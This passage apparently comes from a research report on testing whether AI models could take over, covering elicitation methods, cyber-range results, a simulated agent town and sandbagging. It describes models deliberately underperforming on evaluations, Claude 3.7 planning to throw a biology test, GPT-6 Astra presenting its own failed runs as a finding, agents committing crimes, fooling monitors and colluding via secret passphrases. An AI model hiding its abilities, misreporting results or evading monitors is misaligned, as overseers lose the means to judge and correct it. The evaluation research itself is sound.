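Component scores are also hard to combine into a forecast for a single route. A model that succeeds 60% of the time at each of four stages would complete all four about 13% of the time, if the stages are independent. With three attempts at each stage, it would pass each stage about 94% of the time and complete all four about 77% of the time. Whether it gets three attempts depends on whether a failed attempt alerts someone, which evaluators can't learn from separate tasks that have no defenders.

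The trends report covers models released up to October 2025. In Air and colleagues' more recent experiment, Opus 4.6 usually succeeded in copying a model onto a new machine when it did not refuse. This step had been difficult for the leading models of 2025. The tasks differ, so its success rate can't be compared with the 60% on RepliBench, but the result shows that models' weakness at the later stages in 2025 was a poor basis for confidence about 2026.

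Evaluators could look for a component that is harder to avoid. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some abilities predictably come before others. For example, they say a model will probably be able to do basic programming before it can write code with a complicated hidden back door. But models acquire an ability as general as basic programming long before they are dangerous, so testing for it soon stops being useful. Passing an identity check is a more specific ability, but a dangerous model might lack it and still find another way to get a computer. The ideal component would be an ability that every route requires and only dangerous models have. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify a claim of this kind rigorously.

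Another approach is to list the ways a model could meet one requirement and show that it fails at all of them. For example, it might get computing power by renting it, stealing it, or persuading a person to provide it. Failure at all three would be much better evidence than failure at one, provided that the list has no important gaps.

### Evidence that tests flatter models

There is more reason to rely on failed tests if models generally do worse in the world than in tests. The research group Epoch AI has looked for this gap by giving models its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models in a November trial met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

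Epoch had run a similar trial in October with slightly older models. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

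GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. An AI attempting a takeover alone could make the same kind of mistake and, with no colleague to catch it, spend weeks acting on a false conclusion.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmarks make models look more able than they are. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train models for the benchmark, and the scoring often compares models with earlier AI instead of with people. In Epoch's own tasks, models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgment. Models can also do well at games, which have explicit rules and clear outcomes. Epoch found that in six months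 the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Games and office work differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of clear goals, but the results are consistent with models doing better when goals are clear.

Takeover tests share some of these features. In a hacking exercise, for example, evaluators can check whether the model recovered a hidden string. If that makes the exercise easier than real hacking, a model that fails it is even less likely to succeed in the real world.

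However, hacking gives clear feedback in the real world too, since an intruder usually knows whether a password worked. The gap that Epoch found may therefore be smaller for breaking into computers, which evaluators test often, than for running a business or influencing a government over many months, which they hardly test.

An employer's standard also differs from an attacker's. Epoch needs work that it can publish without corrections, so a model that produced such work one time in ten would be of little use. For an attacker who can keep trying, one success in ten may be enough. But if a single failure would expose the plan, an attacker needs to be more reliable than most employees.

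Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. This makes it less striking that every model fell short on the remaining tasks. The shortfall may also be temporary. When Epoch's Anson Ho tried earlier to automate his own job, AI failed all of his tasks, but he expected this to change by the end of the decade.

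Epoch's results are good evidence that tests can be easier than the world, but almost no evidence about whether tests are smaller. Epoch specified what each model had to deliver, so a model that couldn't design a good graphic had no other way to pass. An AI seeking power could drop a plan that relied on its weaknesses and choose one that didn't. Barnett and Thiergart warn that models may do significantly better in real applications than in controlled tests because an unconstrained setting may allow approaches that the evaluators never tested. A model could be worse than its scores suggest at every task evaluators give it and still have a better route that they didn't think to test.

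### A simulated town

Building a bigger test is one way to deal with missing routes. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) describes a simulated town with more than 40 locations, where ten AI agents live for 15 days. The agents can talk, trade, steal, propose laws and vote on them. They have more than 120 tools, persistent memories, and limited access to live news and the internet. An agent dies if it runs out of energy, and the others can also vote to remove it.

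This setting has many things that a cyber range lacks, including an economy, rival AI systems and others to persuade. The team did not ask the agents to seize power, so the study is mostly about propensity. It is useful here because it shows how much even a large simulation leaves out.

The team ran five versions of the town, four with a single model each and one with a mixture. In the Claude Sonnet 4.6 town, all ten agents survived and committed no crimes. In the Grok 4.1 Fast town, every agent died within four days, amid violence and arson. In the Gemini 3 Flash town, every agent survived, but they committed 683 crimes, according to Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the company's own account of the study. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes, but they neglected to do what they needed to survive, and all died within seven days.

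That last result doesn't establish that OpenAI's models need help to sustain themselves. Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper models because running ten agents for so long is expensive, and they say that the companies' flagship models might behave differently. The failure is also specific to a town where agents must earn energy through particular actions to survive, while a program on a real server can keep running without doing any of them.

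The town had no human inhabitants, so the study can't show how well the agents would persuade people. The Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and offered five bribes. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed vote trades and no completed bribes. Some agents never paid what they had promised, and some that received offers voted the other way or returned the money. These failures may not carry over to people, because the agents were offering small amounts of a made-up currency to other AI systems. Nobody knows whether a person with debts would be harder or easier to bribe.

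Emergence AI also made some crimes in the town easier than they are in the real world and removed some ways of talking past a rule. It gave agents theft, assault and arson as ready-made tools, so an agent could burn down a building with one command. Agents could vote only at the town hall. The software blocked a vote from anywhere else, whatever the agent said, whereas a real official might make an exception for someone with a good story.

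Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, from September 2026, reports the makers' view that this is the best way to find out how AI can behave in the real world. Their paper is more cautious, presenting the findings as illustrations, not causal claims about the models, and calling its measures of crime and governance imperfect stand-ins. Its detailed results come from one representative run of each town, though the team ran each version several times and saw the same general outcomes with different numbers.

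The caution matters most for the claim that safe models pick up bad behaviour from others, which attracted much of the attention. In its account, Emergence AI says that Claude agents adopted intimidation and theft in the mixed town. In the paper, the two Claude agents there committed three violations in 8,168 actions. The Grok agents changed more, and in the opposite direction, committing violations in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Both comparisons rest on a few agents, so they are weak evidence about the models. But they give evaluators a reason to test agents in groups, since an agent may act differently around others.

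*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a later study of a simulated society, identifies a limit that would remain even with better models and more runs: one party runs every agent in such a world, along with the software that applies the rules, and every agent trusts that software. Many real tasks involve agents from several organisations, with nobody in control of them all. An AI shut out by one company could try to move to another company's computers, where the first company has no authority to stop it, but the simulated town had no second company.

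## How elicitation changes what a test shows

Even a test that contained every route to takeover would give too low a score if the evaluators didn't elicit the model's best performance. The formula for the limit on real-world success includes an allowance, d, for this shortfall. Evaluators can reduce d by removing causes of failure other than a lack of ability. Their methods range from rewording a prompt, which costs almost nothing, to retraining the model, which can cost millions of dollars.

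*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compared many such methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase the model's original training compute to get the same improvement. If a model with a web browser does as well as a browserless model trained with five times as much compute, the browser's gain is 5. Most of the methods studied had gains above 5, and many above 20. Any extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

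Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they have little confidence in any single figure. The gains also depend heavily on the task. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on instruction-following tests but no gain on many other language tests. The survey is good evidence that elicitation gaps are often large, but an evaluator can't use it to determine how large the gap is on a takeover test.

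### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

A better prompt changes only the text the model receives, so it cannot give the model a tool it lacks. It can fix failures that happen because the model misunderstood the task or had no room to reason. In the survey, asking a model to think step by step produced a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks.

In the buffer overflow tests of Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval 2, the model read a program's source code and had to supply an input that would exploit a flaw in how the program handled memory. The tests had both problems, because the model had to answer without first writing out any reasoning and couldn't run the program. Meta's researchers took the low scores as evidence of inability, concluding that language models in their present state weren't likely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

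Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically difficult. Human researchers find security flaws by making a guess, testing it and revising it. They built a scaffold called Naptime that let a model work the same way. It provided a tool for reading code, a Python interpreter, a debugger that showed how the program reacted to each input, and an automatic check on whether the attack had worked. The model could take up to 16 steps in each attempt.

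| Model | Original prompt, one attempt | Original prompt, best of 20 | Naptime, one attempt | Naptime, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 19% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 2% | 40% | 99% |

Meta had reported 5% for GPT-4 Turbo, and Glazunov and Brand got 2% when they repeated the test. With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo reached 100% within ten attempts. Repeating the original test 20 times raised its score only to 20%, and every success was a partial solution that earned half marks, so evaluators would not have found out what the model could do by running the original test more times.

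The jump from 2% to 71% combines the effects of Naptime's tools, feedback and longer attempts, and an attempt with 16 steps also uses more computing than a single answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly benefited, and Glazunov and Brand think a model needs a certain level of ability before it can use such a complex set of tools.

The prompt caused much of Gemini 1.5 Flash's remaining difficulty. Neither Meta's prompt nor the one used with Naptime mentioned that the model had to exploit a memory flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence explaining this, the model's best-of-20 score rose from 26% to 72%. Evaluators who stopped after adding the tools would have missed most of the improvement.

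The same scaffold made much less difference on the benchmark's other memory tests. GPT-4 Turbo's score on one attempt rose from 16% to 36%, but better crash detection alone raised it to 32% without Naptime. Some of the problems also had an unintended easy solution. With that removed, Naptime raised the one-attempt score only from 26% to 32%, although it raised the best-of-20 score from 32% to 55%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the elicitation gap measured on one test will be the same on another, even for the same model and scaffold.

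Newer models can do some of this work themselves. Constantin reports that the two OpenAI models that solved Zero Energy built or repaired their own tools, something the AI Security Institute had not seen before in its ranges. When such a model fails, a poor toolkit is less likely to be the cause. But the model could also improve its tools after release without a person's help.

### More computing for each attempt

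A model that runs out of tokens fails even if it was on the right track. Larger token budgets remove this cause of failure if the scaffold also condenses the model's history so that the model can keep working. Larger budgets don't help a model that is stuck on a bad idea.

Small token budgets used to be reasonable for evaluations because most models soon stopped making progress. The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed with models released from November 2025. Working with the security company Irregular, the institute found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. When it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens, models solved about another 8% of its tasks. Even at the larger budget, the average run cost about $10.

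The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. Going from 50 million to 100 million tokens would therefore help about as much as going from 10 million to 20 million, but cost five times as much. Testing can become too expensive long before the model reaches the limit of its ability.

Some evaluators set a low token limit on purpose. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare models released at different times. Six of the tasks would take a human expert at least eight hours. Under the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt but was less reliable on the sixth. When the institute removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth on every attempt too.

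Extra compute helps much more with some tasks than with others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave 12 models much larger token budgets than usual across seven benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on average. On the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points. The small gain might mean the models had reached their limit, but a different scaffold might have helped them more.

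### What the cyber ranges show about budgets

The institute's ranges are closer to a takeover test than most benchmarks are, because the model has to connect many steps. McFadyen and colleagues report results for five models on one of these ranges, the 32-step The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Three models were still completing more steps as they approached the token limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off, probably because it lacked the ability to go further, and Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps.

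According to The Decoder, no model the institute tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. If the institute had stopped every run at 20 million, it would have recorded no complete attacks. With a larger budget, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The institute thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

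Counting completed steps helps evaluators notice when a budget is too small. Suppose a model completes 10 steps with 10 million tokens, 15 with 20 million and 20 with 40 million. It fails the range at every budget, but its failure at 40 million is poor evidence that it would fail at 160 million.

AI agents also need many more tokens for longer tasks. The Decoder describes an analysis of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, in which an agent used thousands of tokens on a task that took a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. Parts of a takeover could take much longer than a week, and if the same relationship held for them, 100 million tokens would be far too few.

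A billion tokens may be affordable. The most expensive of the institute's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost less than $60. If that run used its whole budget, a billion tokens would cost at most about $1,200 at the same rate. Time may be a bigger obstacle for evaluators who have only days to study a model.

Results on the Zero Energy range show how much a time limit can matter. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to hold for "a lot longer". GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. If the institute had stopped each run after 40 hours, at least six of the 11 would have counted as failures. GPT-6.2 Astra was faster. Its quickest solve took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

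Neither range had a security team. In a defended network, defenders would have 40 hours to notice a model that works for 40 hours, so a larger budget may help less in the real world than in the test. The institute can't tell how much less until it adds active defences, which it says it plans to do.

### Many attempts, keeping the best

Evaluators can also run the model many times and keep its best result. This removes failures caused by bad luck or a poor early choice, but not mistakes the model makes every time.

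McFadyen and colleagues compared using a fixed budget for one long attempt with splitting it across ten shorter ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, splitting the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the score rose only from 63% to 65%, probably because short attempts left too little time for hard problems. Newer models generally gained less from splitting, and a few did worse. Evaluators who always use many short attempts might therefore underestimate the newest models.

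Models also do better with feedback on whether an attempt worked. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit further answers to Humanity's Last Exam, their success rate rose by 25 points with automated feedback on whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points without it.

Telling a model whether each attempt worked is realistic for some parts of a takeover. A model trying stolen passwords finds out immediately whether one works, but a model trying to influence a government might wait months to find out if it succeeded, and a failed attempt could expose it. A test that allows unlimited attempts is easier in this respect than a real takeover.

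### Training the model to show its ability

Prompts, tools and extra computing don't change the model's weights. If the model refuses the task or has never practised anything like it, further training, which does change them, may show what it can do.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to train gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity before OpenAI released its weights, because anyone would be able to retrain it after release. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. Newer models are much more capable than gpt-oss, but the study shows in detail what evaluators gain from training a model and what they might still miss.

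#### Removing refusals

The team first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities stayed about the same. Evaluators call a model trained this way "helpful-only".

On a set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After it was trained not to refuse and given further training in biology, it scored above the human expert baseline. In the cyber tests, gpt-oss had never refused, so training it not to refuse made no difference.

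A helpful-only model can still hold back in other ways. Redwood Research's essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (Clymer) gives the example of a model that has learned to imitate people. If an evaluator asks it to fool a detector of harmful behaviour, it may write what a person would write instead of working out the best way to fool the detector. A model might also deliberately underperform only on the tests that matter most to it.

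#### Fine-tuning on worked examples

In supervised fine-tuning, evaluators train the model on successful solutions to similar tasks. This can help a model that has the necessary knowledge but can't yet apply it to the task. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on hacking challenges that another OpenAI model had solved, but this did not improve its scores.

The result may mean that gpt-oss had little hidden ability, or that those examples were unsuitable for bringing it out. Redwood Research warns that a model may do worse by copying people than by using strategies suited to its own strengths. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Training them to work like the experts could take away this useful habit. Good demonstrations are also expensive, so evaluators may afford only a few.

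Fine-tuning can teach a model a new skill as well as reveal one it already had. A model that passes after training on almost identical tasks may not have been able to pass before. This doesn't matter when evaluators are worried about attackers who could do the same training. When they want to know what the model could do unaided, the score after training may be too high, though overestimating the model's ability is safer than underestimating it.

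#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. This doesn't require demonstrations, so the model can find strategies a person would not have thought to show it. But training can't reward a strategy the model never tries. Training also needs a grader that can tell good work from mediocre work.

Wallace and colleagues used this method on 264 hacking challenges, giving gpt-oss a terminal and a web browser. Its score on a separate set of professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. They then tested the model on five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty. Both gpt-oss and o3, an earlier OpenAI model used for comparison, scored 0% on all five networks unless they received hints.

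They also had gpt-oss propose several next steps and choose the best one, which added no more than four points on the hacking challenges. They fitted a curve to the results of repeated attempts and estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but so many failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

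Most of the failures came from general weaknesses. The model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on general work of this kind, so the team wasn't surprised that more practice at hacking made little difference.

Web access hardly helped gpt-oss with hacking either. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%, so testing it on a range without internet access would probably not have hidden much of its hacking ability. This might not be true of a newer model or a different task, and browsing did improve gpt-oss's results in biology.

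OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the "High" danger level in biology or cybersecurity, even with robust fine-tuning. A score of zero after all this effort is much better evidence that a model can't do a task than a zero from a single prompt.

The model might still have done better with stronger elicitation. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training set contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and that their scaffold was simple. They did not use one that tracks progress and assigns parts of the work to other agents, although earlier researchers had improved results that way. A score of 0% also doesn't show how close the model came to succeeding. Hints could raise scores above zero, which suggests that at least some of the failures were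 not by a wide margin.

### What people could draw out and what a model could do alone

OpenAI wanted to know what a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss do. Redwood Research calls this kind of testing human-bounding elicitation, because it puts an upper bound on how dangerous people could make a model by prompting it, building software around it or training it. A test team stands in for the attackers, and the bound holds if the team is at least as capable as they are.

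Redwood Research imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The team would probably outnumber all such terrorists combined and be more skilled. If the contractors can't get a model to help with an attack, the terrorists probably can't either.

Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model itself might do in deployment, where situations may bring out behaviour that the test did not. Evaluators need a stand-in for the model, usually a version they have prompted or trained to do the dangerous task at least as well as the real one would. Comparing staff numbers and skills no longer helps, because the question is whether the model would find methods that the staff did not.

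A takeover test needs this second kind of limit, because an AI attempting a takeover would choose its own methods. Suppose attackers could use a model to break into a certain type of network on 5% of attempts, and evaluators using the same model succeed on 10%. Because the evaluators did better than the attackers, 10% is a safe estimate for misuse. But if the model acting alone could succeed on 30% of attempts by a method neither group had considered, 10% would be a serious underestimate for takeover, and the evaluators couldn't discover this by comparing their results with the attackers'.

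In an example from Redwood Research, a model might use what it learned in training to recognise the writing style of an anonymous Twitter account and work out who runs it. It might then use that knowledge to convince the AI monitoring it that a situation is real and not a test. A safety tester in a hurry would be unlikely to find the same fact, so they would not prompt or train the model to use it.

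Training can't easily fill this gap. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators can fine-tune a model on known kinds of security flaw but have no examples of undiscovered kinds. Reinforcement learning could in principle find such flaws, but only if the model tries the right things and the grader detects success. Redwood Research adds that a future model might learn on the job over a month, even if developers can train it only on tasks that last days. Developers would then have no direct way to bring out what it could do after that month.

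Gpt-oss was poor at managing its own work, so it would probably achieve more with a skilled team directing it than on its own. That is less clear for the models that built their own tools in Zero Energy.

Redwood Research describes what a developer would need to show to claim the second kind of limit. If the evaluators rely on a helpful-only model, they should list the ways it might underperform, then show that training removed most of these and that the rest are unlikely. If they rely on training for the particular task, they need to show that any underperformance in the test would also have appeared in training, that it would have earned a lower reward there, and that the training was effective enough to remove it.

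The requirement about rewards becomes harder to meet as models improve, because people have to recognise when work is worse than the model could have produced. Redwood Research notes that people can compensate for a while by spending more time, such as by taking a week to judge something an AI did in five minutes. This stops working once the model's best work is good in ways that people can't recognise at all.

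Evaluators still need the first kind of limit in case a person orders the takeover. Redwood Research recommends repeating the tests as methods improve.

### When to stop

Evaluators need some basis for deciding that they have done enough. The most common is that further effort has stopped helping. McFadyen and colleagues measure this by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

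growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

Growth is the number of percentage points the model would gain from ten times as many tokens if the trend continued. Growth below 1 point is considered weak. Suppose a model scores 40% with 50 million tokens and 42% with 100 million. Dividing the 2-point gain by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, gives growth of about 6.6 points, so the model is still improving. Its growth would be weak if the doubling had added less than about 0.3 points.

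A difference that small is hard to detect. If evaluators run a cyber range ten times, each success changes the completion rate by 10 percentage points. They would need thousands of runs to establish that the rate had risen by less than 0.3 points. By this measure, all ten models the institute tested on its shorter hacking tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

A flat curve may also reflect how the test was set up. McFadyen and colleagues warn that time limits, poor handling of the model's history or a lack of chances to revise an answer can all stop progress. A curve is also flat when a model scores zero at every budget. On The Last Ones, every model's completion rate stayed at zero up to 30 million tokens, but some models' rates rose beyond that point.

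Irregular has proposed another measure, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. If 20 attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $100. Cost per success usually falls as the budget for each attempt grows, then rises when the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that would fail anyway. Evaluators can choose the budget at which it is lowest.

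This is a sensible way to estimate what an attack would cost a criminal, but it suits a takeover test less well. It produces no estimate when every attempt fails, which is the case this report considers. It also treats an expensive success as unimportant, even though an AI would need to take over only once.

A second team can sometimes find capabilities that the first one missed, as Project Zero did with Meta's benchmark. If a team with new ideas and more time raised the score by only a point or two, evaluators would have better reason to think that little capability remained to be found. But teams often read the same papers and use similar scaffolds, so similar scores may only mean that both teams missed the same things.

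Results from different teams are also comparable only if the teams used the same test. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The AI Security Institute found that the same model could solve Zero Energy, which follows many of the best practices in cyber defence. Because the targets were different, these results don't conflict, and they don't show which team was better at eliciting the model's abilities.

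### Whether a margin is enough

Barnett and Thiergart object that no principled method shows when elicitation is complete. Their objection applies to all of these rules, since meeting any of them shows only that evaluators have stopped finding improvements.

A large enough safety margin can allow for capabilities that a test missed, and Redwood Research accepts such a margin where training does not remove all underperformance. Davidson and colleagues propose a similar "safety buffer", in which developers introduce protections while a model is still below the level they consider dangerous. If better tools and prompts could plausibly improve a model as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute, a developer would introduce protections before the model's training compute came within a factor of 20 of that level.

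Choosing how many points to allow for missed ability is hard. Raising the token budget on SWE-Bench Pro added 0.3 points, while Naptime added 69 points on the buffer overflow tests, compared with Glazunov and Brand's own repeat of the original. An allowance of 10 points would have been enough in the first case and far too small in the second. Combining methods can also increase the gain. In Davidson and colleagues' survey, fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text had a gain of more than 67 on mathematics tests. Having the same model answer many times and taking the most common answer raised the gain to more than 2,000. Davidson and colleagues don't know how large the total could become if developers combined many methods.

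Evaluators could estimate the margin for a model by giving one team a limited budget and a second team far more time, computing power and freedom to retrain the model. The difference between their results would show how much the first team had missed. Open Philanthropy wanted to fund related research on how quickly the returns to each method diminish. It also asked for upper bounds on what a model can do "within available budgets", which is a more modest aim than finding the limit of what it could ever do.

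A margin estimated in this way can be convincing for human attackers, because the second team can have more resources than any attacker the developer is worried about. It is less convincing for a model acting alone. The second team can show what the first one missed, but as Redwood Research points out about elicitation tests in general, evaluators can check their methods only against performance that someone has already observed. If the model has a strategy that neither team can elicit, the measured difference between the teams will not include it.

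## Models that do not show what they can do

All the teams of evaluators may also miss a strategy because the model is withholding it. Most tests give a model no motive to hide what it can do, since a model that wanted power would lose nothing by translating French well. But a high score on a takeover test could lead the developer to watch the model more closely, retrain it or never release it, so a power-seeking model would have good reason to fail. Clymer's essay for Redwood Research compares such a model to a prisoner whose warden says "try to escape so I can see how clever you are".

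Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is an especially damaging cause of failure because the models with the most to hide are the most likely to do it. Suppose again that evaluators put the chance that a model is capable of takeover at 20%, and that their test misses 10% of the capable models that try. If the model fails, the estimate drops to about 2.4%. But if half of the capable models fail on purpose, the test misses 55% of them, and a failure lowers the estimate only to about 12%. A second test would hardly help, because a model that failed the first on purpose would probably fail the second for the same reason.

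### Deliberate and accidental underperformance

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) reproduces an early case. Claude 3.7 took a biology test after reading that a high score would prevent its deployment. In its written reasoning, it planned to get some answers wrong to stay under the 50% threshold. Then it suspected that the real test was of its ethics and submitted correct answers, so its score alone gave no sign of the earlier plan.

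Most underperformance probably has more ordinary causes. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) includes 32 cases in which a model, unprompted, gave up on a task with ample resources left. A model may also imitate how people work even when it has better methods, or refuse the task outright.

A model that is averse to causing harm may hide what it knows instead of refusing to answer. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions about virology and other biosecurity topics. Some models knowingly gave wrong answers to avoid disclosing something harmful. An evaluator who counted only refusals would have mistaken those answers for ignorance.

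Developers can cause underperformance too. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that an attempt to erase a model's dangerous knowledge may only stop the model from showing it. A dishonest developer could do the same on purpose. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, compare this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions.

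These causes have the same effect on the score, but some are easier for evaluators to remove. Clymer expects that an aversion to harm would show up across many tasks, so general training that includes a few dangerous tasks should remove it. Sandbagging confined to a few important tests would be harder to remove.

### The case for training it away

Clymer argues for training on the grounds that the sandbagging would also appear on the training tasks and that training would then remove it. The second claim relies on a simple picture of sandbagging, in which the model has to go through some reasoning such as "this is an evaluation, so I should do badly". If dropping that reasoning would raise the score, training will probably remove it. This shouldn't take many examples, because "don't hold back" is a simple rule, and developers already need very few examples to stop a model from refusing requests.

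Whether sandbagging appears in training depends on how closely the training tasks resemble the test. Clymer imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks, one of which is collusion between AI systems. The developer trains the model on five tasks chosen at random and tests it on the other five. If the model holds back only on collusion, there is a 50% chance that collusion is among the test tasks and the model was not trained on it.

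A model that holds back on only a few tasks risks being noticed, because a low score among many high ones looks odd. If it holds back on many tasks to avoid standing out, it is more likely to be caught in training. The model faces this dilemma with hacking, where evaluators have many related tests and a fair idea of how the scores should compare. The dilemma is weaker for skills that nobody knows how to predict, such as Clymer's example of a model's ability to manipulate its own internal workings to fool a detector.

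Good demonstrations let evaluators say more exactly what training guarantees. In Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, Shlegeris and Stastny give the example of training a model on a grandmaster's chess moves. A model that still plays worse than a grandmaster after this training probably couldn't play that well before either, but one that plays as well as a grandmaster might have been better than a grandmaster all along. Demonstrations therefore help show that a model lacks an ability only up to the demonstrator's level, and only if the model doesn't need its own methods to succeed.

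### Tasks that people can check but not do

For some dangerous tasks, evaluators can check whether a model has succeeded but can't do the task themselves. In *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* (2023), Carlsmith hypothesises that if a model that isn't wildly superhuman can do a task, and people can check whether it has done it, existing training methods can get it to do the task, with rare exceptions. Suppose nobody on a team can hack a certain computer, but only someone who had hacked it could make a blue banana appear on the screen. If a model could do this but was strongly disposed not to, the hypothesis implies that the team could probably train it to produce the banana anyway.

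If this is true, then for much of what takeover tests cover, a model's failure after serious training is good evidence that it lacks the ability. Evaluators can check whether a model has broken into a server or started a copy of itself, but they can't check in advance whether a two-year plan to gain influence over a government would work.

The main argument for the hypothesis is that the model already has the knowledge, so training only has to bring it out. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who contrasts a sandbagging model with a Soviet spy on the Manhattan Project. Training strengthens whatever in the model helps with the task and weakens whatever doesn't. Nobody had done this to the spy's nervous system, so he could help with the research and keep his loyalties.

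The main argument against this hypothesis is that training needs some successful behavior to strengthen. If all the model's attempts fail, and nobody knows what a good attempt looks like, evaluators have nothing to reward. Carlsmith therefore also states a weaker hypothesis, limited to tasks that people can already do.

One reply to this objection relies on the model's caution. A model may not know which tasks people can demonstrate, especially if other AI systems are helping them. If it holds back on a task they can demonstrate, they can train it on the demonstrations and perhaps change its motives as well. So it might decide that sandbagging isn't worth the risk. Carlsmith points out that the model's caution would then be preventing the sandbagging, rather than the power of training. Evaluators would be relying on a guess about the model's calculations, and he remains unsure whether the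 hypothesis is true.

A comment on Carlsmith's post describes a likely exception. Copies of a model might share a secret passphrase that tells them when to act together against people. Evaluators could check whether the model had revealed the passphrase by seeing whether another copy began to misbehave, but the model could easily avoid ever saying it. Evaluators might accept one such exception if they knew about it, but a safety argument would require them to know beforehand which failures were exceptions.

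Other commenters asked what "capable" means. If it means that a little training would bring the ability out, the hypothesis is true by definition. One proposal was to call a model capable if it would do the task after seeing at most 1,000 demonstrations, even if nobody could actually write them. The developer would then have a much larger budget for getting the ability out in practice, perhaps 1% of the cost of the original training.

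The same commenter objected that spending 1% of the original training budget on each of 1,000 abilities would take ten times that budget. Most abilities would therefore get only a small training attempt, and small attempts often fail for reasons unrelated to sandbagging. The commenter suggested making ten large attempts on randomly chosen abilities and hoping that the model would stop holding back on all the others too. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how far the effects of such training spread to other abilities, which researchers have measured.

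### What a few demonstrations can recover

Greenblatt and colleagues tested elicitation on models whose hidden ability they could measure. They trained each model to do its best when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the ability without the password. The main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, criticising faulty code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. The models were small even for 2024.

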